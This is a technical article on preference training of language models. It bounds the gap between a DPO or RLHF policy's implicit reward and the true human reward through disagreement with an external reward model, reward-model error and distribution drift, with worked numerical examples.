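# Bounding the gap between a policy's implicit reward and the true reward

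## Implicit, external and true rewards

Language models acquire much of their behaviour in a late stage of training, in which people compare pairs of responses and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a newer method, DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

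A trained model's implicit reward for a response measures how much more likely training has made that response, and it can be computed for any response. The true reward is whatever score would reflect what people want from a response. Nobody observes the true reward, so researchers have to bound the gap between the two indirectly, mainly by using the external reward, which is the score from a separately trained reward model.

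### One comparison

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a prompt and asks for a summary. Response A mentions the clause that lets the landlord end the lease early. Response B reads more smoothly but leaves that clause out. A human rater reads both and picks A.

The usual way to connect that choice to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from their match results. Write r*(A) and r*(B) for the true rewards of the two responses. The model puts the probability that a rater picks A at

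P(A over B) = σ(r*(A) − r*(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

σ is the logistic function, and its argument, the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, is the margin. At a margin of 0, raters split evenly between A and B. At a margin of 1, 73% of them pick A, and at a margin of 3, 95% do. If r*(A) = 2 and r*(B) = 1, the margin is 1, so about one rater in four will pick B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these choices are ordinary noise. This is an assumption about people, and it excludes some possible preferences. For instance, the model cannot represent a group of raters in which majorities favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

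To fit an external reward r̂ to such choices, the developer minimises the log loss. For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l it is

loss = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)),

averaged over all the comparisons. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that minimising this quantity amounts to matching the predicted win rates to the win rates among the raters. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick A. A reward model with a margin of 0 between the two responses has an average loss of 0.69. At a margin of 0.99, where the predicted win rate is exactly 73%, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.58. At a margin of 3 it is 0.86, so gross overconfidence costs more here than failing to tell the responses apart. With only one rater there is no such minimum, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which is one root of the overfitting seen in DPO.

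### Pursuing a reward while staying close

A language model is a policy that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref. In the lease example, we assume for simplicity that A and B are the only possible responses. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.25 and B a probability of 0.75, and training changes these to 0.711 and 0.289.

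One measure of the change is the density ratio, the probability of a response under one policy divided by its probability under another. For A it is 0.711 / 0.25 = 2.84, and for B it is 0.385. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.711 × log 2.84 + 0.289 × log 0.385 = 0.47.

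KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical.

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty on this divergence:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a small β the policy piles its probability onto the responses with the highest reward. With a large β it barely leaves the reference.

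This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, so both terms fit under one expectation:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Take out a factor of −β, and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so that it can move into the denominator:

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))].

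The expression in square brackets looks like the log of a density ratio, except that its denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Call the sum Z and divide by it. This gives a proper policy,

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

Z depends on the reward and the reference policy but not on π, so the choice of π affects only the divergence from π_r. This divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique optimal policy.

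The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The trained probabilities in the lease example came from this formula with the true reward and β = 0.5. The true margin of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, raising them from 1:3 to about 2.46:1.

### Reading the reward back out of the policy

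The formula also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The remaining term is the implicit reward, and it can be computed for any policy π, however it came about:

h(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

For the trained policy in the example, h(A) = 0.52 and h(B) = −0.48. Their margin is 1, exactly the true margin.

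DPO rests on this inversion. Since the derivation assumed nothing about the reward, it also holds for the unobservable r*, as Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. One can therefore stop trying to approximate r* with a reward model and instead approximate the policy that would be optimal for r*. In practice this means putting h in the place of r̂ in the log loss:

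DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

The term β log Z(x) cancels because it appears in both rewards. Without that cancellation the method would be impractical, since Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. The remaining terms can be computed from the probabilities of two texts under two models.

### Every policy is optimal for something

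Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward h, so the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", does not guarantee that a DPO policy is optimal for a reward worth having. When h is put into the formula for the optimal policy, the factor exp(h/β) is π/π_ref, so multiplying it by π_ref gives back π, with Z = 1. Lai and colleagues state the result for any policy that gives no probability to responses the reference policy rules out.

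Suppose a badly behaved policy gives A a probability of only 0.10 in the lease example. At β = 0.5, its implicit rewards are −0.46 for A and 0.09 for B. The policy is exactly optimal for a reward that scores B, which hides the landlord's clause, 0.55 higher than A. The untrained reference policy is also optimal, for a reward of zero everywhere. Algebra guarantees that a policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so this optimality is no evidence that the reward resembles r*. That evidence has to come from outside the policy, either from human choices or from a reward model whose own error has been bounded.

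### The constant that preferences cannot fix

No number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can reveal a constant added to the true reward of every response to that prompt. If we add 10 to the true reward of every response to the lease prompt, the margin between A and B is still 1, and raters still split 73 to 27. The optimal policy also stays the same, because the extra factor exp(10/β) multiplies both the weight of every response and the normalizer Z, so it cancels. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

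Rafailov and colleagues group rewards that differ only by such a per-prompt constant into one class. They prove that all rewards in a class imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). DPO can therefore work with h without excluding any class of rewards. It only fixes the constant by convention, choosing the reward in each class for which Z = 1.

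The convention makes a direct comparison of h with r* uninformative. Even for the optimal policy, h(A) is 0.52 and r*(A) is 2, a difference of 1.48. The difference for B is also 1.48, because under the optimal policy r* exceeds h by β log Z for every response. A useful measure of the gap has to ignore any difference that is the same for all responses.

Margins remove the constant, and so does the standard deviation over responses to one prompt (the "spread"), because it subtracts the average. The spread depends on how often each response occurs, so it always needs a specified distribution. The true reward in the example has a spread of √(0.25 × 0.75) × 1 = 0.43 when responses are drawn from the reference policy, and 0.45 when they are drawn from the optimal policy.

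Margins and spreads carry the same information on average. If y and y′ are two independent draws from the same distribution and d is the difference h − r*, then

average of (d(y) − d(y′))² = 2 × (spread of d)².

The reward gap, the spread of h − r*, is thus the typical error in a margin divided by √2. With many prompts, one has to compute the spread within each prompt before averaging over prompts. Pooling all the responses first would mix in the differences between the prompts' constants, so a collection of optimal policies would show a large gap. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the same correction when they estimate how strongly a reward depends on features such as response length. They subtract each prompt's average from both the reward and the feature before running the regression.

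The table lists the rewards for the lease example and adds an invented reward model. The last column gives the spread of each reward's difference from r* over responses drawn from the reference policy.

| Reward | A | B | Margin | Spread of difference from r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| External reward | −0.30 | −1.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Implicit reward, optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 0 |
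| Implicit reward, policy with 10% on A, β = 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.09 | −0.55 | 0.67 |
| Implicit reward, optimal policy, computed with β = 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The external reward has the wrong sign for both responses but is still the closest to r* of the three imperfect rows. In practice, we can't compute the last column because it requires r*. We can compute the spread of the difference between the implicit and external rewards. A bound on the reward gap starts from this spread and adds an allowance for the reward model's error.

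### β as a unit

The policy in the table's last row is optimal at β = 0.5. It shows a gap of 0.35 only because its implicit reward was computed with β = 0.1.

The log of a density ratio is a pure number that describes how far the policy has moved. Multiplying by β converts it into units of reward, much as an exchange rate would. Under Bradley–Terry those units are fixed, because a margin of 1 has to mean 73% of raters. If a policy is exactly optimal for r* at one value of β and an analyst uses another value β′, the apparent gap is

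|β′/β − 1| × (spread of r*),

which here is 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.35. The slip is easy to make. Rafailov and colleagues themselves used β = 0.1 in most of their experiments and β = 0.5 for summarisation, so anyone who carried the usual value over to the summarisation model would shrink every margin fivefold.

With RLHF, the right value of β can be hard to establish. Multiplying the reward by a constant c while holding β fixed has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c. Lamparth and colleagues stress that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. They also discuss reward whitening, a common way to stabilise training that divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. If the nominal β is 0.05 and the rewards in a batch have a standard deviation of 4, the effective β, in the reward model's original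 units, is 0.2. The standard deviation drifts as the policy changes, so the effective β also drifts and may not match the configured value at any stage of the run.

Some differences of scale are real errors in the policy, and choosing whichever β brings h closest to r̂ can hide them. Suppose DPO training at β = 0.5 produces an implicit margin of 3 between A and B, where the true margin is 1. The policy now gives A a probability of 0.993, while the optimal policy would give it 0.711. The policy has moved too far, but multiplying h by a third would make the margins match. The analyst therefore has to take β from the training setup before measuring the gap.

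## Splitting the gap into disagreement and reward-model error

Take any external reward r̂. The difference between the implicit and true rewards splits into two pieces:

h − r* = (h − r̂) + (r̂ − r*).

Only the second piece involves the unobservable r*. The split is an identity, so it holds however good or bad the reward model is.

Now fix one prompt and one distribution over responses. Write D for the disagreement (the spread of h − r̂), M for the reward-model error (the spread of r̂ − r*) and G for the reward gap (the spread of h − r*). The usual formula for the variance of a sum gives

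G² = D² + M² + 2C,

where C is the covariance of h − r̂ and r̂ − r*, that is, the average product of the two after subtracting each one's mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C lies between −DM and DM. Putting these extremes into the formula gives (D − M)² ≤ G² ≤ (D + M)², or

|D − M| ≤ G ≤ D + M.

The right-hand half is the triangle inequality. We can think of h, r̂ and r* as the corners of a triangle whose side lengths are the spreads D, M and G. The variance formula is then the law of cosines. Without knowing the angle between sides D and M, which depends on C, we can only say that G is at most D + M and at least |D − M|.

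The arbitrary constant in h doesn't affect any of the three spreads. The inequalities hold for each prompt, so they also hold for the averages of D, M and G over many prompts. D and M have to use the same distribution.

### A policy that agrees with a mistaken model

Suppose the tenant's prompt from the lease example now has three possible responses. Response a is a vague summary, b is an accurate one, and c is polished but gets the notice period wrong. The reward model scores c highest because it is polished. With β = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

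| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Implicit reward h | −0.35 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| External reward r̂ | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| True reward r* | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| h − r̂ | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| r̂ − r* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| h − r* | −0.35 | −0.50 | 0.49 |

The implicit reward of c is 0.5 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.69, and the other two are calculated the same way. The values in the row for h − r̂ are nearly equal, so the policy and the reward model almost agree up to a constant. The mean of that row under the trained policy is −0.377, and the deviations from it are 0.030, −0.123 and 0.070. Squaring them, weighting the squares by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, summing, and taking the square root gives D = 0.08.

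The reward model's error is 0.8 on c and zero elsewhere. Its spread is 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.6), so M = 0.39. The same calculation for the last row gives G = 0.45, just under the bound of 0.47.

The policy ranks the three responses in the same order as the reward model, with similar margins, so the disagreement D is small. But it gives c a probability of 40%, whereas the policy that is optimal for the true reward would give it 10%. This error produces about 0.17 of regularised regret, the shortfall in true reward after the penalty for leaving the reference policy. A small D is a reason to trust the policy only if the reward model is reliable, and here the reward model is not reliable.

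### Checking the reward model on older responses

Computing M under the trained policy requires human judgements of that policy's own responses. The developer usually has judgements of older responses instead, often from the reference policy. The table below gives the spreads under both distributions.

| | Responses from the trained policy | Responses from the reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
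| Disagreement D | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Reward-model error M | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Upper bound D + M | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Reward gap G | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Lower bound \|D − M\| | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The reward model looks more accurate on the reference policy's responses because only one in ten of them is c. Adding the error from the right-hand column to the disagreement from the left-hand column gives 0.32, which does not bound the true gap of 0.45.

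To repair this, let μ be the distribution on which the developer checked the reward model, and let κ be a number large enough that the error's spread under π is at most κ times its spread under μ. Then

G under π ≤ D under π + κ × (M under μ).

This three-part bound combines the disagreement on fresh responses, the reward-model error on old ones, and a drift factor κ that connects the two distributions. One safe choice of κ is the square root of the largest density ratio of π to μ, which in the example is √4 = 2. The bound is then 0.08 + 2 × 0.24 = 0.56. It is looser than 0.47, but the analyst can compute it without new human judgements.

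The derivation is elementary, and several recent papers contain parts of it. The closest is a proof by Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They study policies that learn to match their implicit margins to a reward model's, on responses they sample afresh each round. They bound the distance from the optimal policy's implicit reward with the same triangle inequality, using the reward model as the intermediate term.

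Kim and colleagues' drift factor multiplies the disagreement, though. They want a guarantee under the optimal policy's distribution, which nobody can sample from, but training makes the disagreement small only on the current policy's responses. They therefore need the drift factor to bound the disagreement under the optimal policy, whereas they define the reward model's error under that policy from the outset. An analyst auditing a finished policy is in the opposite situation, because they can easily sample from the policy and compute D, but the human judgements come from a different distribution. In training, more rounds and larger batches shrink the disagreement, but the theorem's guarantee never falls below a floor set by the reward model's error.

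Other papers consider only the reward model's error. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) transfers it from the reference policy's responses to another policy's, working with margins throughout. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound the average of r̂ − r* under the current policy by the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data times the square root of the average squared density ratio. This square root can't serve as κ, because the bound is on the average error, not its spread. In the example, the square root is 1.43, while the spread of the error grows by a factor of 1.63, from 0.24 to 0.39.

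*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats drift as an added term, equal to a constant times the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). This term is zero when the policy has not moved, which amounts to assuming that a reward model with ideal inputs makes no errors on the original responses. That is a strong assumption for a model fitted to noisy choices.

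### What a large disagreement proves

A large D loosens the upper bound, but it also raises the lower bound. If the reward model is accurate and the policy disagrees with it strongly, the policy's implicit reward must be far from the true reward.

Suppose the developer replaces the reward model with a better one that scores c at 0.3 instead of 1 and leaves the other scores alone. The new model's error under the trained policy is only 0.05. The policy has not changed, but its disagreement with the new model is 0.40. The gap therefore lies between 0.36 and 0.45, and its actual value is near the top of that range.

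Both reward models give nearly the same upper bound, 0.47 and 0.45, but the analyst learns much more from the better one. In practice, the analyst doesn't know M, only a ceiling on it. Given D = 0.08 and a ceiling of 0.39 for the original model, the gap could be anything from 0 to 0.47. It would be zero if h matched r* exactly and the reward model's true error were 0.08, which the ceiling allows. The lower bound of 0.31 in the table is correct, but using it requires knowing that the reward model's error is actually 0.39.

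A ceiling on M therefore supports only one half of the lower bound, G ≥ D − M, and this is positive only when the disagreement exceeds the ceiling. The drift factor fits in here as well:

G under π ≥ D under π − κ × (M under μ).

For the better model, the error on reference responses is 0.03. Subtracting twice this error from 0.40 still leaves a gap of at least 0.34, so in this case the conclusion holds despite the drift.

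The other half, G ≥ M − D, is useful when someone has found a definite fault in the reward model, because a policy that follows the model closely must share some of its error. If human judgements of fresh responses show that M is at least 0.3, and D is at most 0.1, then G is at least 0.2.

### When the upper bound is tight

The correlation between h − r̂ and r̂ − r*, which is C divided by DM, determines where G falls between its limits. G equals D + M at a correlation of 1, √(D² + M²) at 0, and |D − M| at −1. In the example, C is 0.022 and the correlation is 0.69. With no correlation, G would have been 0.40.

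The correlation is positive when the policy overrates a response relative to the reward model and the reward model overrates that response relative to people. This happens with c, whose true margin over b is −0.3. The margin is 0.5 under the reward model and 0.69 under the policy.

There is a general reason to expect this from a policy that has overshot its reward model. Suppose that h equals s × r̂ up to a constant, with s greater than 1. Then h − r̂ is (s − 1) × r̂, and

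C = (s − 1) × (variance of r̂ − covariance of r̂ and r*).

The second bracket is positive whenever the best straight-line prediction of r* from r̂ has a slope below 1, as expected for a noisy reward model with the right overall scale. The slope in the example is 0.17. Overshooting therefore moves the gap towards the upper bound. A policy that undershoots the reward model has s below 1, which makes C negative and reduces the gap.

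If the policy's error h − r* is uncorrelated with the reward model's error r̂ − r*, then D² = G² + M², because the disagreement contains both errors. The gap is then √(D² − M²). With D = 0.5 and M = 0.3, it would be 0.4, smaller than the disagreement alone and half the upper bound of 0.8. Independent mistakes therefore don't justify the estimate √(D² + M²), which assumes that the reward model's error is uncorrelated with the disagreement h − r̂.

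A DPO policy and a reward model trained on the same comparisons are unlikely to have independent errors, because both learn the raters' mistakes. In the example, the correlation between their errors is 0.99.

### Average and worst-case errors

The triangle inequality also holds for measures other than the standard deviation. Kim and colleagues use the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, which gives less weight to rare large errors. A worst-case version uses the largest error in any margin. The table applies all three measures to the trained policy, with the sums computed before rounding.

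| Measure | Disagreement | Reward-model error | Upper bound | Actual gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Spread | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Largest margin error | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The worst-case bound is exact here because the comparison of c with b is the worst one for both terms.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a worst-case bound of this kind. If the reward model's largest margin error is ε, the resulting error in the log of the probability ratio between two responses is at most ε/β. In the example, that is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The odds of c over a are 1.23 to 1 under the policy that is optimal for r̂ and 0.25 to 1 under the policy that is optimal for r*, which is a difference of a factor of about 5, or e^1.6. A larger β reduces the effect on the policy's probabilities but not the error in units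 of reward, because the implicit reward multiplies the log ratio by β, which turns ε/β back into ε.

A worst-case bound covers every comparison, which no bound on the spread can do, and it needs no drift factor as long as the maximum is taken over every response the new policy might write. It also bounds the spread, because a standard deviation is never more than half the range. The range in the example is 0.99, so the gap can't exceed 0.50 under any distribution over the three responses.

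Nobody can measure the maximum error over all possible texts, and the largest error in a test set is only a lower bound on it. Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one response, which it overrates by 10 and which the policy writes once in a million samples. The worst-case error is 10, and the spread is 0.01. A test of a thousand responses would almost certainly miss the fault. The spread is the more useful figure for a developer who wants to know how the policy usually behaves, but it is badly misleading for one who worries about users searching for that response.

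### Several reward models

With several external models, the analyst can compute a range for the gap from each one and keep only the overlap, which runs from the largest lower bound to the smallest upper bound. The resulting range is valid if the ceiling on each model's error is valid. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one of those ceilings is wrong.

Comparing two reward models can also reveal error without any human judgements. By the triangle inequality, the spread of the difference between the two models is at most the sum of their errors. The two models in the example differ by 0.7 on c and agree elsewhere, so their difference has a spread of 0.34 under the trained policy. At least one of them must therefore have an error of 0.17 or more. The comparison can't identify which one, and it can't detect an error that both models share.

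The other option is to average the models' scores. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy is optimal for the average of n reward models, its true reward falls short of that of the policy optimal for r* by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem requires bounded rewards and models drawn independently from a common source, such as separate training runs. It also requires the models' errors on each response to average to zero over that source.

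That last condition carries most of the weight. Suppose each of n models has an error with spread M, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of the models then has an error of

M × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If M = 0.39, averaging four models with uncorrelated errors reduces it to 0.20. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reduce it only to 0.31, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.28. If every model overrates c by 0.8 because the raters were impressed by polish, averaging won't reduce that error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work. Retraining on the same comparisons with a new random seed won't remove it, because every run learns from the same raters' choices.

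## How large the reward model's error can be

Each of these bounds requires an upper bound on M, the spread of the difference between the external reward r̂ and the true reward r*. Nobody can compute M directly, but a developer can check how well the reward model predicts raters' choices. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, good predictions imply that r̂ is close to r*, up to the usual constant. The size of the remaining error depends heavily on how large the true margins can get.

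### From prediction loss to reward error

Take one pair of responses with true margin m*, to which the reward model gives a margin m. Raters pick the first response with probability σ(m*), so the expected log loss is

L(m) = −σ(m*) log σ(m) − (1 − σ(m*)) log(1 − σ(m)).

Its derivative is L′(m) = σ(m) − σ(m*), which is zero at m = m*. Its second derivative is L″(m) = σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which doesn't depend on the true margin m*. The second derivative is 0.25 at m = 0 and shrinks towards zero as m moves away from 0 in either direction.

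Now suppose that both margins lie between −R and R. The curvature over that interval is at least σ′(R), so the loss rises at least as fast as a parabola with that curvature:

L(m) − L(m*) ≥ ½ σ′(R) (m − m*)².

Let ε be the average excess loss, the amount by which the expected log loss exceeds the best possible. Averaging both sides over pairs gives

average of (m − m*)² ≤ 2ε / σ′(R).

We can check the formula against the raters who split 73 to 27. For them, a reward model with a margin of 0 has an excess loss of 0.69 − 0.58 = 0.11. With R = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.06 on the error, and the actual error is 0.99.

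The bound gets much worse as R grows. The table uses ε = 0.01 throughout. Each spread in it is the root-mean-square margin error divided by √2, which is correct when the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the distribution on which M is defined.

| R | Win rate at margin R | σ′(R) | Ceiling on root-mean-square margin error | Largest possible margin error | Ceiling on M | Largest possible M |
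| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1.73 | 10 | 1.23 | 5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 21 | 20 | 14.8 | 10 |

At R = 10 the bound is vacuous, since two margins between −10 and 10 can't differ by more than 20. But R = 2 is a strong assumption because it requires that raters never favour one response by more than 88 to 12, which rules out comparing a good answer with gibberish. The developer can clip the reward model's margins to any range but can't control the true margins.

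The reward model's error can be large because log loss measures errors in probabilities, and near certainty, very different margins give almost the same probability. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the predicted ones. If the true margin is 10 and the reward model puts it at 4.6, the predicted win rate is 99.0% instead of 99.995%, and the excess loss is only 0.01. The figure of 21 in the table is too pessimistic because it applies the smallest curvature to the whole interval, but an error of 5.4, as in this example, is possible.

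### Why nobody can simply read off ε

The loss on held-out comparisons is ε plus the best possible loss, which depends on how often raters would choose differently when shown the same pair. One label per pair doesn't show how often that happens.

Suppose a reward model has learned only that longer responses win 73% of the time. It gives the longer response a margin of 0.99 in every pair, and its held-out loss is 0.58. If raters split 73 to 27 on every pair, the reward model is perfect and ε is zero. But raters might instead be nearly unanimous on every pair, with true margins of 5 or −5, and favour the shorter response in about 27% of pairs. The best possible loss is then 0.04, ε is 0.54, and the typical margin error is 4.6. With one label per pair, nobody can distinguish these cases without finding the feature that predicts when raters favour the shorter response.

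A second label on each pair, from another randomly chosen rater, tells them apart. The two raters would choose differently on 39% of pairs in the first case and on 1.3% in the second. These labels also provide a ceiling on ε. If the first response wins with probability p, two raters choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), and the best possible loss on the pair is at least 4 log 2 × p(1 − p). Hence, apart from sampling error,

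ε ≤ held-out loss − 1.39 × (share of pairs on which two raters choose differently).

In the first case this gives an upper bound of 0.04, though the true value is zero. With R = 2, that bound still allows a margin error of 0.84. More labels per pair would tighten the estimate. A developer without repeated labels must assume a noise level, and any mistake in that assumption becomes an error in ε.

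### What more comparisons buy

Learning theory offers a ceiling on the excess loss that requires no repeated labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive one for reward models trained on weighted comparisons. When every weight is 1, their result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 4 × (Rademacher complexity) + C √(2 log(2/δ) / n).

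Here n is the number of comparisons, and C is the largest possible loss on a single comparison. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the available reward models can fit pure noise. The theorem assumes independent comparisons and a bounded loss.

Suppose R = 5, so that C is about 5, and δ = 5%. With 100,000 comparisons, the last term alone is 0.043, which allows a margin error of 3.6. Reducing that term to 0.01 takes about 1.8 million comparisons. These figures leave out the complexity term, and its standard estimates are usually too large to be useful for very large networks.

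The theorem compares the trained reward model only with the best one in its class, whereas ε compares it with the best possible prediction. Ackermann and colleagues note that the class generally doesn't contain the true human reward. More data can't remove the gap between the best model in the class and the best possible prediction, and that gap may change once a new policy generates different responses.

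Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the squared error in the reward in terms of the number of comparisons. The bound is inversely proportional to two constants. One is the smallest curvature of the loss, which for Bradley–Terry is σ′(R), so large margins again loosen the bound. The other measures how well the comparisons link the possible responses. If some response hardly ever appears in a comparison, this constant approaches zero and the bound goes to infinity. The theorem also assumes a correct model of human choice, a bounded true reward that varies smoothly with its input, and a fixed, finite set of possible responses.

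The guaranteed bound on the squared error shrinks slowly as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, its main term falls as n^(−s/(d + 2s)), where d is the number of input dimensions and s measures the smoothness of the true reward. With d = 10 and s = 1 the exponent is −1/12, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons. Text has far more than ten dimensions. The theorem identifies what the error depends on, but a developer can't use it to calculate M.

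Luo and colleagues obtain a better rate when people have clear preferences. Under their margin condition, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with probability below ½ + t is at most proportional to t^(α/(1 − α)). Larger values of α mean that the best response is nearly tied with another one less often. The condition improves the bound on a different quantity, the true reward lost by always choosing the response with the highest predicted reward. This loss is at most proportional to the squared reward error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). When the squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound on the loss falls by a factor of 10 without the condition, 32 at α = 0.5, and nearly 1,000 as α approaches 1.

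None of this reduces M. Clear preferences make the best response easier to identify, but they also mean larger margins, where the loss is flat and the size of a margin is hardest to determine. Luo and colleagues ran a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons and two possible responses per prompt. They made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by resetting their win probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The lost reward rose with the share of ambiguous comparisons, but they didn't report the error in the size of the margins, so the simulation doesn't show whether clearer preferences reduce that error.

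### The right order with the wrong margins

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the winner the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins. If r̂ = c × r* with c > 0, the ranking is perfect, but M is |c − 1| times the spread of r*.

Best-of-N sampling, a popular way of building preference data, can produce this kind of error. The developer draws N responses from a model, labels the best one as the winner, and pairs it with a rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which reward Bradley–Terry training would learn from an unlimited amount of this data, assuming that the judge always picks the response with the highest true reward.

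Their cleanest result is for a rejected response that is a fresh draw from the same model. The learned reward of a response is then the log of its probability of being the winner divided by its probability of being an ordinary draw, plus a constant. Let F(y) be the share of ordinary draws that score no higher than y. If each individual response is rare, y wins about N × F(y)^(N−1) times as often as it appears in a single draw, because the other N − 1 draws all have to be worse. The learned margin is therefore approximately

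(N − 1) log(F(y) / F(y′)).

For responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles, this is 0.69 with N = 2, 2.08 with N = 4, and 10.4 with N = 16. The better response always scores higher, but the formula doesn't include the true margin between them, which could be 0.1 or 10. The judge reports only which response is best, so the data don't show how much better it is.

Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N draws, choosing either a random one or the worst. The better response then wins every comparison in the data. As with a single rater, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the size of the learned margins depends on the limits the developer puts on the reward model.

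When the better response always wins in the data, the difference between the learned and true rewards can grow without limit even when the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues claim this more generally, but the claim is too strong for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite margins. For those raters, minimizing the loss fixes the margin of every pair in the data. If the comparisons also link all the responses to a prompt, the learned and true rewards for that prompt can differ only by a constant, which M ignores.

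As N grows, best-of-N sampling also leaves few comparisons between two middling responses, because nearly all the pairs include a top one. Pukdee and colleagues measure this effect with connectivity. They take two reward functions and divide the mean squared difference between the functions' margins on the training pairs by the same quantity on the pairs of interest. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two reward functions in the class. In their experiments, it fell as N rose.

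When the training pairs aren't independent draws from the distribution on which M is defined, the analyst divides the ceiling on the squared margin error by the connectivity before converting it to a spread. With a connectivity of 0.1, a margin error of 0.44 on the training pairs allows an error of up to 1.38 on independent pairs.

Accuracy is a poor indicator of how large a reward model's error is. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data, Pukdee and colleagues found that 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with N = 2. This helps a developer who has few labels and needs only a ranking, but it doesn't show that the two reward models had similar margins.

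### Errors that unlimited data would leave

Suppose one rater in fifty clicks at random, and the developer fits a Bradley–Terry model without allowing for this. The random clicks shift each choice probability by at most one percentage point. Even so, with unlimited labels on a pair, the fitted margin is 4.1 when the true margin is 5, and 4.6 when it is 10. Random clicks keep every win rate below 99%, so no fitted margin can exceed log 99, or about 4.6. Small margins change little, and a true margin of 1 becomes 0.98.

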